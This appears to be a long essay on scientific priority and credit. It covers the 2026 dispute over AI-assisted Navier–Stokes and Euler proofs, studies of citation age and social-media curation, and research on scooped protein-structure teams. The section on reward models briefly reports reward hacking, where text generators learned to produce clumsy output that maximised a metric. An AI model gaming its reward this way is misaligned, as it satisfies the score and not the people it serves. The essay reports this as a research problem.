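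Both sides also relied heavily on other people's work. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, most mathematicians in the area looked for singularities with computer simulations and then proved that the errors were small enough. Luis Martínez-Zoroa instead built singularities without computers in his 2021 dissertation. By 2023, he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had made a version of the Euler equations break down under a rough force.

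Their method combines infinitely many well-behaved flows. Each flow needs only a smooth force, but the sum of the forces may not be smooth. Simple waves have the same problem. If each wave is half as high as the one before and four times as frequent, infinitely many of them add up to a curve so jagged that it has no slope anywhere. The remaining task was to keep the total force smooth, and both AI-assisted teams appear to have done so. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, but the main text of OpenAI's announcement doesn't name either of them.

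### From a private project to a public dispute

Buckmaster and Alpöge worked privately for about a year, using Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports that they obtained the Euler result on 15 August and checked the first AI-written proof in Lean on 22 August. They then tried to turn that proof into a paper people could read.

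OpenAI had been training a new model since 28 August. On 1 September its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems, and they started running the model on all the open ones. Buckmaster heard that news of the project had reached OpenAI and wrote to a mathematician there on 3 September. OpenAI asked for details and offered computing resources.

OpenAI's agents, copies of the model working together, finished the Navier–Stokes proof on Saturday 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started. The Lean version took another 17 hours. On Sunday Buckmaster spoke to Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. OpenAI says it had believed until then that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too. Shortly before midnight on Monday, Buckmaster announced the pair's results and published an account of the talks. OpenAI's announcement followed about twelve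 hours later.

The pair had wanted more time to write up their results. Quanta Magazine reports that they released them early after OpenAI heard about the work, and that Buckmaster apologized for one of their three papers, calling it "AI slop". The race therefore made the result harder for other mathematicians to use, at least at first.

The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents working at once. Work on that problem took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). Bubeck estimated the computing cost at several million dollars. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career*, OpenAI said a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort. The software developer Simon Willison got the same figure by applying the public price of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems. At that price,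 the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

### Conflicting accounts

Most of the private conversations are known only from the people who took part. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* compares the two men's accounts. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's allegation about the choice of approach, and *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough* (Wright, 2026) quotes his questions about private data.

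| Subject | Buckmaster's account | Reply from Bubeck or OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship | Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. | Bubeck denies ever asking to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he thought an Anthropic employee shouldn't be an author of OpenAI's proof. |
| Threats | Bubeck asked, "Why would you ruin your career?" Buckmaster took this as a threat. | Bubeck apologized for the wording and says he retracted it at once. He says he was asking why anyone would risk a career over unfounded accusations. |
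| Private data | Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on the pair's Codex sessions and got no answer. He does not accuse OpenAI of using them. | OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. |
| Approach | OpenAI concentrated on the forced version after learning of the pair's work. | OpenAI says it gave the forced and unforced versions to separate groups of agents, and learned what the pair had proved only after finishing. |
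| Human input | Bubeck's claim of "very little human input" was untrue. | Bubeck says his team lacked the expertise in fluid dynamics to contribute to the mathematics. |
| Anthropic's role | The collaboration was private, without official backing from either employer. | Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models, so he couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. |

The accounts of authorship may be closer than they first appear. Bubeck says one option was for Buckmaster to be lead author of a rewritten version of OpenAI's proof. Both men may therefore be describing a proposal to leave Alpöge off that paper, and disagreeing about whether this would have taken away credit Alpöge had earned. Bubeck had earlier texted Alpöge to offer the pair all the academic credit for Navier–Stokes, but at that point OpenAI thought they had solved it themselves.

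The claim of "very little human input" is hard to accept without qualification, given OpenAI's own description of the work. Its staff divided the agents into groups, moved them between problems, gave them the Euler solution and passed useful findings between groups. They may have contributed no mathematics, as Bubeck says, but they directed the agents' effort.

Whether the pair's private data helped OpenAI is harder to settle. In its announcement, OpenAI said that de-identified data from their use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it "cannot rule out" the possibility. It later said an investigation had found that their Codex prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the system. Those months include the August breakthrough but not the earlier part of the project. The Pioneer notes that OpenAI has not published the materials behind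 the investigation or the agents' full logs, so outsiders mostly have to rely on OpenAI's account.

The pair's type of account also matters. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, while people with personal ChatGPT accounts have to opt out, according to Mills (2026) in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

A similar suspicion surfaced the same week. Torres (2026), in *No. 025*, passes on a LinkedIn post saying that the mathematicians Andreas Thom and Gábor Kun believed their ChatGPT conversations had contributed to an earlier OpenAI result about infinite groups. Torres sees a possible pattern, but two unconfirmed suspicions are weak evidence for one.

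### How a rumour redirected computing power

OpenAI acknowledges that the rumour prompted its effort. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium Prize problem and "were curious if ours could do it too". The rumour was wrong, since the pair had not solved any of those problems, but it was enough to start a project costing millions of dollars before there was a paper to read.

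The rumour led OpenAI to try famous problems that week, but it then chose Navier–Stokes because of its agents' progress. The rumour did not single out Navier–Stokes, and OpenAI tried every open Millennium Prize problem and several easier ones. It moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes only after nearly 100 agents had solved the unforced Euler problem in about 50 hours. If the Euler agents started at the same time as the first agents, the concentrated effort on Navier–Stokes lasted at most 38 hours.

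OpenAI might have tried them soon anyway. Its new model had just done unusually well on mathematical benchmarks, which OpenAI gives as its other reason for the effort. The rumour may have changed only the timing, but even a few weeks would have mattered to Buckmaster and Alpöge. They needed that time to finish a readable paper and might have used it to get further towards Navier–Stokes.

Mathematicians often respond to such news in the opposite way, by staying away from the problem. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician posting on Mastodon, described a custom that gives senior researchers a reason to leave a problem alone when they hear that a colleague's student is working on it. The custom protects the student and spreads researchers over more problems. A company that can start thousands of agents within a day has much less reason to avoid a problem that others are already working on.

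In a post that Wright quotes, Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, warned that researchers may now stop sharing promising directions. In 1963 Merton described secrecy as a product of the priority rule, but the risk is greater if a vague rumour can bring in a competitor with enormous resources. Nobody seems to have measured whether mathematicians have become more secretive since September. Keeping quiet would not fully protect them, since Buckmaster and Alpöge worked in private and the news still got out.

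### The medallists' declaration

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration that the goals of AI companies and mathematicians are "severely misaligned". *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories argue that solving problems is a means to understanding, but that companies use famous problems as benchmarks. They write that rushed announcements leave no time to write up the proof properly, pick out the new ideas or cite earlier work. They also say that ideas conceived by AI will never fully develop unless mathematicians are willing to work on them.

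A computer can verify a hundred-page proof that no person has understood, but other mathematicians need to understand the proof's ideas before they can use them elsewhere. If they resent how a company got its result, they may be less willing to study the proof.

A week later, the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, but not everyone agreed with it. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) shared the sense of crisis but objected to treating understanding as the only proper goal. Some mathematicians, including Gowers, care most about solving problems and value understanding as a way to do so. Gowers disclosed contacts at OpenAI and free access to its models, but no payment. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that mathematicians' idea of a valid proof has changed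 before, and that communities already have to work together to understand very long human proofs.

Neither objection answers the complaint about citations. Gowers is mainly concerned with what mathematicians want from a problem, and Nguyen with how they come to understand a proof. A company could accept both arguments and still wait until it knew whose ideas its system had used.

### Two more results from AI companies

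In October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical theory. Proving this is half of another Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI had approached a group of physicists about the result, and five of them formed a committee to check it.

The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak, but the proof passed the committee's stronger tests. In a November statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) added that the earlier work behind the proof was "not properly credited". Lean could not have detected this because it checks only whether a theorem follows from its assumptions, not where the ideas came from.

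The committee had drawn criticism for holding back OpenAI's material while checking it. It defended a short delay on the grounds that readers would then get the proof together with an account of its correctness and credit. But it decided that it shouldn't set such a policy alone, and on 25 November it released the remaining material unassessed, with the problems it already knew of. Its statement does not name the people who deserved more credit, so readers of the statement alone won't know which older papers to look up.

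AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that on 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a basic logic puzzle, must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Anthropic dated its model's main algorithm to 16 October.

Unlike the Navier–Stokes and Euler results, this was a multiple discovery of the same result. The same-day release could mean that one company hurried when it heard about the other, or that they agreed on a date. Either way, other computer scientists got two versions to compare. That is one benefit of rivalry, although the field might have learned more if one company had spent the same resources on a different problem.

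### What has changed since September

AI companies have shown little sign of changing their published rules because of the dispute. By early December, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appeared to have announced a new policy on crediting researchers whose work their systems build on, or new limits on training with users' unpublished research. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech on 10 September after researchers criticized the company, but that did not change how it handles credit or data.

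OpenAI's use of an outside committee for Yang–Mills is a more useful change in practice. In September, company staff negotiated credit privately with people who had an interest in the outcome. The committee could examine attribution publicly and say that it was inadequate. It isn't clear whether the earlier dispute led OpenAI to seek this review, and nothing obliges the company to seek one again.

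Mathematicians' own institutions had already set out stricter expectations. The Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, called in June for proper attribution, disclosure and independent review. On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute said in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its prize rules remained valid, and it defended their "unhurried" evaluation. OpenAI does not intend to claim the Navier–Stokes prize, so the institute may have more influence over who gets historical credit than over what companies do next.

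### How far the case applies to machine learning

A Millennium Prize problem is unusually well suited to this kind of race because everyone already agrees that it is important, people spreading a rumour can identify it in a few words, and a computer can check the answer. Ideas in machine learning seldom have all of these advantages. For example, a lab could not have assigned 10,000 agents to "solve" residual networks after hearing that a rival had done so, because the design's value became clear only when people trained it and compared the results.

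The closest equivalent in machine learning is a well-known benchmark. A company that hears a rival has made a large gain on one may well put more computing power into the same task. The companies in the dispute also compete in machine learning, so this reaction is plausible, but a single week of mathematics can't show how often it happens. The case also has little bearing on ideas whose importance nobody recognizes in advance, since rumours about them would attract few competitors.

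This case shows how a neglected approach can gain attention when somebody has the means to finish it. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had worked outside the mainstream for years, and the AI-assisted results brought their method to a much wider audience. Buckmaster helped by naming them prominently and saying that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal, much as Correns had put Mendel's name in a title. In the disputes over deep learning, by contrast, the people who got older ideas to work often didn't know about the earlier work or said little about it.

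For many problems in AI safety, a computer cannot check whether a solution works. A company could set thousands of agents to find a defence against harmful requests, but without a formal definition of harm, Lean could not confirm that they had succeeded. Competition for priority may therefore lead researchers to work on the safety problems that are easiest to score, even if others matter more.

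## Observational studies: which papers machine learning authors cite

Many authors in the case histories overlooked older work, but a few famous cases can't show how common this is. Citation data are better evidence of general habits but weaker evidence of causes, because an author's fame, a topic's popularity and a paper's quality tend to be correlated.

### How old are the works that authors cite?

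The age of a citation is the number of years between a paper and a work it cites. A 2024 paper that cites works from 2023, 2019 and 1994 has citation ages of 1, 5 and 30 years. The mean age is 12 and the median is 5, so a single old reference can raise the mean a lot.

In *Forgotten Knowledge*, Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023) calculated the ages of works cited in about 71,500 language-processing papers in the ACL Anthology. About 62% of the cited works had appeared in the previous five years, and only 17% were more than ten years old. Authors most often cited papers published one year before their own. After that, citations halved with roughly every four additional years of age. The share of citations to works at least ten years old rose to about 30% in 2014, then fell to about 17.5% in 2021.

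Reference lists also grew by about 42% between 2014 and 2021. If a typical list had 100 references in 2014, about 30 of them were old. By 2021 it would have had 142, about 25 of them old. If authors had kept all 30, the share of old references would still have dropped from 30% to 21%, so most of the decline came from adding new references rather than removing old ones.

Singh and colleagues worry about "citational amnesia", the failure to cite enough good and relevant old work. They acknowledge that they can't measure this directly, because experts would have to judge which old papers were good and relevant. Researchers are right to stop citing some old papers, because better methods have replaced them.

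In *Citation Amnesia*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) compared language processing with 20 broad fields from 1980 to 2023, sampling 1% of each field's papers from a database of about 240 million. Their abstract reports that citation age has fallen from its earlier peak by 12.8% in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, but in the body of the paper these figures describe the share of citations to works more than ten years old. The corresponding drop for the 20 fields together was 2.2%. Over the whole period, language processing had the lowest mean citation age, at 9.4 years, compared with 9.6 in machine learning, 11.5 in mathematics and 14.9 in history.

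Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, examined about 300,000 arXiv papers in 15 fields from 2013 to 2022. In the four AI fields, mean citation age fell from above 12 years to below 7. These are some of their figures:

| Field | Mean citation age, 2013 | Mean citation age, 2022 | Papers submitted, 2013 | Papers submitted, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 17.6 | 7.2 | 1,383 | 2,114 |
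| Machine learning | 10.9 | 7.6 | 696 | 13,754 |
| Language processing | 10.9 | 6.2 | 219 | 7,133 |
| Computer vision | 9.5 | 5.9 | 662 | 14,625 |
| Cryptography and security | 9.7 | 7.6 | 460 | 2,843 |
| Data structures and algorithms | 13.0 | 14.2 | 704 | 1,237 |
| Partial differential equations | 14.9 | 17.2 | 2,211 | 3,952 |

The artificial intelligence category exaggerates the overall fall. About half of its decline happened between 2013 and 2014, when submissions to it also halved, so the kind of paper people put there may have changed. The average still fell sharply in the other three AI fields, from 10.5 years to 6.6.

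All three studies found that language processing papers have shifted towards citing newer work, but their figures differ. For 2021, Singh and colleagues put the share of old citations at 17.5%, while Nguyen and Eger put it at 3.7%. Both teams took reference lists from Semantic Scholar, a free index of research papers, and the difference between conference papers and preprints seems too small to explain the gap. Nguyen and Eger also checked some lists by hand and found missing and wrongly assigned references. It is therefore safer to compare years within one study than levels across studies.

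### Are authors forgetting, or is the field growing?

Nguyen and Eger argue that a fast-growing field produces so much new work that the average reference has to become younger, and a simple model shows how this could happen. They don't think authors have become more forgetful.

Suppose authors' interest in a paper decays at a rate $\lambda$ as it ages, while the number of new papers grows at a rate $g$ per year. Fewer papers came out in earlier years, so the number of papers of age $a$ is proportional to $e^{-ga}$. Multiplying this by the interest in each of them gives the number of citations to papers of that age:

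$$e^{-ga} \times e^{-\lambda a} = e^{-(\lambda+g)a}, \qquad \text{mean citation age} = \frac{1}{\lambda+g}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the mean age of cited papers is 10 years if the literature isn't growing and 5 years if it grows at a rate of 0.1, even though interest in each paper decays equally fast. When the field doubles in size, each author is half as likely to cite a particular old paper, but twice as many authors could cite it.

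A change in a literature's growth rate takes time to have its full effect on citation age. If a literature of constant size started growing at a rate of 0.1 a year, the mean citation age would drop from 10 years to about 7.4 after a decade, and would get close to 5 only later.

In Nguyen and Eger's data, the mean age of citations in language processing fell from 10.9 years to 6.15. In the model, $\lambda + g$ therefore rose by 0.07, from about 0.09 to 0.16. Submissions to the main ACL conferences rose from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, a growth rate of about 0.18 a year. Part of this growth may have begun before 2013, and only an increase in the growth rate lowers the mean, but growth could still plausibly explain the entire drop. The means for 2020 to 2022 (6.3, 6.1 and 6.2 years) also fit, because the mean should eventually level off under steady growth.

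But authors who lost interest in old papers faster would produce the same result. The formula contains only the sum of $\lambda$ and $g$, so researchers can't distinguish forgetting from growth using the mean citation age alone.

Wahle and colleagues argue that growth in the number of papers doesn't explain the decline in citation age. When they divided each field's mean citation age by the logarithm of its number of papers, the result still fell by 10.4% in language processing. The correlation between the number of language processing papers and their mean citation age was only 0.19. They also point out that many fields are growing, but their citation habits have changed in different ways.

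The adjustment is a poor test of the growth explanation, because in the model the mean citation age depends on a field's growth rate, not its size. If a field grows steadily from 1,000 to 2,600 papers a year while its mean citation age stays at 5 years, the adjusted figure falls by 12%, even though authors are citing exactly as before. The correlation has the same weakness, since it also uses the number of papers rather than the growth rate.

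The comparison between fields is better evidence. Wahle and colleagues found that the humanities have cited fewer old works since about 2015, which growth in AI can't easily explain. They suggest that preprints, pressure to publish and reviewers who prefer recent references may have contributed. However, Nguyen and Eger found that citation ages rose in the areas of mathematics and physics they examined. The two teams used different databases, so differences in data may again explain the disagreement.

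Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking whether individual papers' yearly citations fade faster than those of earlier papers did at the same age. *Keeping Score* (2025), a study of the main conference on human–computer interaction, recommends "forgetting curves" that account for the growing number of publications. Singh and colleagues also describe a 2015 study of about 25 million papers in medicine, molecular biology, physics and chemistry, which found that citations to newer papers faded faster. Its authors attributed this to the growing number of papers, since readers have limited attention. If they are right, growth in publications causes some of the forgetting.

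Under either explanation, a newcomer is less likely to know a particular old paper, and so more likely to rediscover its idea and publish it again. Old papers can also regain attention. Wahle and colleagues ranked papers from the 1980s by their citations in the 1990s and again by those in the 2000s, and the two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.04. But they left out papers with fewer than ten citations, which are probably the ones later researchers are most likely to miss.

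Few figures cover the years since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examines papers from ten AI conferences, but its data also end in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, mean citation age was 4.79 years for papers with industry funding and 5.03 for papers with no stated funding, a difference of less than three months. Language models tend to cite older papers than people do, according to *Citing Less Critically* (2026), so authors who let these models suggest references may start to reverse the trend toward citing newer papers.

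### Does it help if a famous account shares a paper?

A paper may lack readers because of its age, but also because thousands of new machine learning papers compete for attention every month. Some people on X (formerly Twitter) have built large audiences by picking out a few of these papers each day.

Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024) studied two such accounts, AK and Aran Komatsuzaki, in *Position: AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process*. They collected papers that the accounts had shared between December 2018 and October 2023, half of them within a day of their appearing on arXiv. They paired each one with a paper that the account hadn't shared, matching them on nine characteristics, including the same venue and year and a similar topic, number of authors and author citation record.

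The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, compared with 14 for the matched papers. For the papers Komatsuzaki shared, the medians were 31 and 12. The two results aren't independent, because AK also shared 65% of Komatsuzaki's papers.

The accounts may simply choose better papers. To check this, Weissburg and colleagues compared review scores for 939 pairs and found no significant difference between shared and unshared papers. They also used the scores to correct for hidden differences in quality. They reasoned that sharing a paper shouldn't change its reviews, so if shared papers got better reviews, they were probably better to begin with. For example, if shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the more cited half of papers and 5 points more likely to be in the better reviewed half, the corrected effect would be 14 points.

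Without the correction, shared papers were 19 percentage points more likely to be in the top half by citations, 16 points more likely to be in the top quarter and 9 points more likely to be in the top tenth. The correction made these effects smaller, but all stayed clearly above zero.

This is careful work, but review scores don't capture everything that makes a paper citable. Reviewers may give the same score to a neat theoretical result and to a new dataset that hundreds of people will use and cite, and an experienced curator can probably tell which will be cited more. The correction also works only if hidden differences affect reviews and citations equally. Although the reviews were meant to be anonymous, some reviewers may have seen the posts.

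Yang, Tian and colleagues (2025) provide independent evidence that people on social media pick papers that do well. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* examined 20.9 million papers from all fields, published between 2012 and 2019. Scientists on Twitter tended to post papers with more citations than others from the same field and year, and this tendency was strongest among those with the most followers. The posts may have caused some of those citations. But if scientists are good at spotting important papers, comparing shared and unshared papers will overstate the effect of sharing.

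### Randomized trials of tweeting

A randomized trial avoids this problem because chance decides which papers get a post. Researchers have run several such trials outside machine learning, and none of those described here found a significant increase in citations.

For *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (2024), Branch, Côté and colleagues tweeted about randomly chosen papers from 11 life science journals and compared them with others from the same journal and month. The tweets increased downloads and online attention. After three years, the tweeted papers had 7% more citations in one database and 12% more in another, according to the abstract on PREreview, a site for reviewing preprints. Neither difference was statistically significant. A small benefit is possible, but the trial does not support one as large as AK's, whose papers had about 70%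 more citations than the matched ones.

Two medical trials were less informative. *A randomized controlled trial of social media promotion in neurosurgical publishing* covered 177 articles, about half of which got one post from the journal's account. After two years, the promoted articles had a mean of 5.4 citations and the others 7.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The posts didn't increase website visits or downloads, so hardly anyone seems to have acted on them. *The impact of Twitter/X promotion on visibility of research articles* covered 162 cardiology articles. Promotion raised their online attention scores, but both groups had a median of one citation after a year.

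These trials don't refute the study of AK and Komatsuzaki. A journal's post may do little for an article that doctors can already find, while a popular account that posts a preprint on its first day may determine whether many researchers ever hear of it. But the contrast suggests that part of the large difference in machine learning comes from which papers the two accounts choose. The accounts could test this by randomly leaving out some of the papers they would normally share.

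If even half of the difference is due to sharing, curators matter in priority disputes. When two teams post the same idea in the same week and a curator picks one of the papers, that paper may get most of the readers before anybody compares the dates. In Rubin and Schneider's simulation, well-connected discoverers had this advantage. A curator can give it to an unknown author or increase a famous author's advantage. Yang and colleagues found that social media spread attention more evenly than mainstream media. The top 50 universities produced 21% of papers but got 43% of mainstream coverage and 31% of Twitter coverage.

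### Do ideas from large companies spread further?

Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited*, analysed 166,455 AI papers and tried to trace ideas, not only citations. They treated phrases in abstracts as "memes" that authors can pick up from the papers they cite.

Their main measure is the sticking factor. Suppose 200 papers cite work whose abstract uses the phrase "induction head", and 30 of the 200 also use it. The phrase has a sticking factor of 30 ÷ 200 = 0.15. To screen out ordinary language, they also calculated how often a phrase appears in papers that don't cite any work containing it. If it appears in 10 of 10,000 such papers, the rate is 0.001. A phrase's meme score is its sticking factor divided by this rate, multiplied by how common the phrase is.

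Giziński and colleagues then calculated sticking factors separately for phrases in papers by universities, by Big Tech companies and by both together. Across all phrases, they found no significant difference between university-only and Big Tech-only papers. They concluded that talk of Big Tech's domination is oversimplified. But when they compared the same phrase across groups, its sticking factor was highest when the cited paper came from Big Tech and lowest when it came from a university.

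The second comparison is more relevant to credit because the phrase stays the same and only who used it changes. It suggests that authors are more likely to adopt an idea when it comes from a large company, though company papers may also have better experiments or free software. Only about 0.5% of the papers were purely from Big Tech. Giziński and colleagues also had to drop 138,878 records without a standard identifier, which many machine learning conference papers lack.

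The method is also limited for studying rediscovery because it tracks words. If a company popularizes a new name for an old idea, the method gives a high sticking factor to the new name but not the original. It would count "double descent" as a new meme, although people had studied the same peak under other names for decades.

Gnewuch and Ruas later grouped papers by funding instead of employment. They found a median of 86 citations for papers with industry funding, 44 for those with public or charitable funding and 10 for those with no stated funding. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than expected, but the excess was larger within each of the other two groups.

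They also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% and 2% in the other groups, but these percentages match each group's h5-index divided by its number of papers. A group with an index of 570 has 570 papers with at least 570 citations each. A group ten times as large, with equally good papers, would have a higher index, but not ten times as high, so dividing by the number of papers favours small groups. They found a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations, and took this to mean that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. The correct figure is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

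The difference in medians remains, but Gnewuch and Ruas didn't match papers by topic, author or computing budget. Companies can choose to fund people who are already successful, and widely cited tools such as the programming library PyTorch come from companies. The data therefore show that industry-funded papers get more citations, but not that the funding causes the difference.

### AI safety, AI ethics and the rest of machine learning

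Researchers can also miss a paper because it comes from another community. In interpretability, newcomers and language researchers published in different places and often missed each other's work. Recent studies have looked for similar divisions around AI safety as a whole.

AI safety research has become more visible. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which deals with harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Silva notes that general machine learning and language processing conferences publish most peer-reviewed technical safety work, so safety researchers share venues with the rest of the field.

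Silva argues, from the perspective of Black studies, that the usual definition of safety leaves out racial harm. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and 11% of them mentioned direct harms to society, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The method explains part of this contrast. Each paper could belong to only one class, and the definition of ethics included discrimination but the definition of safety didn't, so the model would tend to label a safety paper about racial bias as ethics. The growth of safety research is harder to explain by the method.

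Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, and linked researchers who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of these links joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random.

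Roytburg and Miller also warn that the connection between the groups depends on very few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 52.9% with the safety and ethics labels shuffled. Most research networks depend on a few prolific authors, so this is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

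The division may be less sharp than the headline figure suggests. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by keywords in their papers, and 51% of the authors in their network had a mixed record. They measured contact by co-authorship, partly because citations are a noisy measure of influence, but people can read, cite and use each other's work without writing a paper together. Their results therefore leave open whether the two groups overlook each other's ideas.

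*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) describes the research as more continuous. It maps which terms occur together in peer-reviewed safety papers and finds four clusters, including one on the safe control of agents and one on classifiers that cope with unusual data. It concludes that AI safety is a natural extension of how engineers have always tried to make technology reliable. However, shared terms don't prove that researchers read each other's work. Spam-filter researchers and image-classifier researchers both wrote about "adversarial" inputs, but one group missed the other's papers.

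### Reward models and evaluation metrics

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, directly measured citations in research on reward models, one of the main tools for making language models behave as people want. A reward model scores possible answers by estimating how good a person would think they are, and training pushes the language model towards answers with high scores. An evaluation metric estimates the same thing, but researchers use it to compare finished systems.

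For each year from 2021 to 2025, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers on each of two subjects, reward models and metrics, along with roughly 10,000 citations per subject. Fewer than 10% of the citations went from one subject to the other. Almost 40% of the citations in reward model papers went to other work on reward models or reinforcement learning, while 15% to 20% of those in metrics papers went to other work on metrics.

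A cited paper counted as work on metrics only if its title or abstract contained "metric" or "metrics", so these percentages leave out relevant work under another name. Gehrmann also doesn't estimate how many citations between the subjects to expect. Some separation is reasonable, because a reward model has to judge many kinds of answer, while a metric usually judges one quality, such as the accuracy of a translation.

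But the missing citations had practical consequences. In the 2010s, researchers often trained text generators using metrics as rewards. Systems rewarded for using the same words as a reference text learned to produce clumsy sentences that scored well. This is reward hacking, which is also a problem in training language models today. The 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that helped popularize training with reward models, did not cite this earlier work on text generation.

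Gehrmann also ran a 2022 translation metric on a recent test in which reward models pick the better of two similar translations. The test's creators had concluded that difficult translations needed more sophisticated methods, but they hadn't tried any dedicated translation metric. The 2022 metric was right 86% of the time for translations from English into Chinese, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a much larger model. From English into German, it scored 68%, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 69% for another large model. It did much worse on translations into English, scoring 59% from both languages, while GPT-4o scored 71% and 77%.

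In a second test, models had to judge whether the original article supported a summary. A metric trained for this task correlated at 0.59 with human judgments, and the best general language model at 0.50, though the metric had the advantage of training on similar data. Still, researchers who build reward models could have used either metric as a baseline that takes little compute, and would have learned sooner where their own models were weak.

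## Natural experiments: what happens to scientists who come second

When two teams finish the same work at about the same time, luck may mostly decide who publishes first, so comparing the teams can show how much priority itself matters. Scientists say the slower team has been "scooped."

Races to publish the same result are hard to find. In most fields, two papers on the same question use different methods and data, so neither makes the other redundant. Experts would need too long to judge the overlap between thousands of papers. Scooped scientists may also abandon their projects, so a study of published papers would miss the people who lost the most.

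### A record of unpublished work

In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, the economists Hill and Stein (2025) avoided these problems by using the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Structural biologists usually work out a protein's shape by growing it into crystals and exposing them to X-rays. Each protein is a chain of amino acids, so a computer can compare chains to check whether two teams worked out the shape of the same protein or closely related ones.

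Journals require scientists to deposit a structure in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) before they publish it. The PDB keeps the structure secret until about the time the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the PDB releases the structure after a year. The archive therefore includes finished projects that never led to a paper.

Hill and Stein counted two projects as a race if both teams had deposited their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB) before either became public. The team whose structure was released first won, and the loser had finished its work without seeing the winner's. For example, teams in Leiden and at the University of California, Irvine, solved the same protein complex in 2013. Leiden had collected its X-ray data seven months earlier, but Irvine deposited its structure on 27 March, a week before Leiden, and the PDB released it on 19 June,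 two months before Leiden's. Irvine's paper appeared in *Science* and got 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a specialist journal and got 39.

There were 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. This excludes near ties, in which the releases were less than two weeks apart.

The outcomes of these races weren't entirely random. About 28% of the winning teams came from the world's top 50 universities, compared with 22% of the losing teams, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that winners and losers were alike overall. But their structures were almost identical in quality, and their records and institutions predicted only about 6% more citations for the winners. Adjusting for such differences lowered the estimated citation penalty from 24.5% to 20.8%, so the imbalance probably explains little of the penalty.

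### What second place costs

Scooped papers received about 21% fewer citations in five years than the papers that beat them. For every 100 citations to the winner, the loser got 79, which is

$$\frac{79}{100 + 79} \approx 44\%$$

of the total. Theoretical models of such races often give the winner everything, but here the loser got nearly half.

Scooped projects were also only 2.6 percentage points less likely to lead to a paper than winning projects, 88% of which did. Their chance of appearing in one of the ten leading journals fell by 6 points, from 32%.

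The journal in which a paper appeared accounted for most of the citation penalty. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the scooped one had 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer after Hill and Stein adjusted for journal. Leading journals such as *Science* and *Nature* published some scooped papers, but 90% of these were already under review when the rival's structure came out.

The citation penalty also grew with the delay. Papers whose structures came out within a month of each other got about the same number of citations, while a delay of eight months was associated with a penalty of around 50%. The delay itself may not have caused the whole penalty, because some of the slower teams may have been revising their papers or losing interest.

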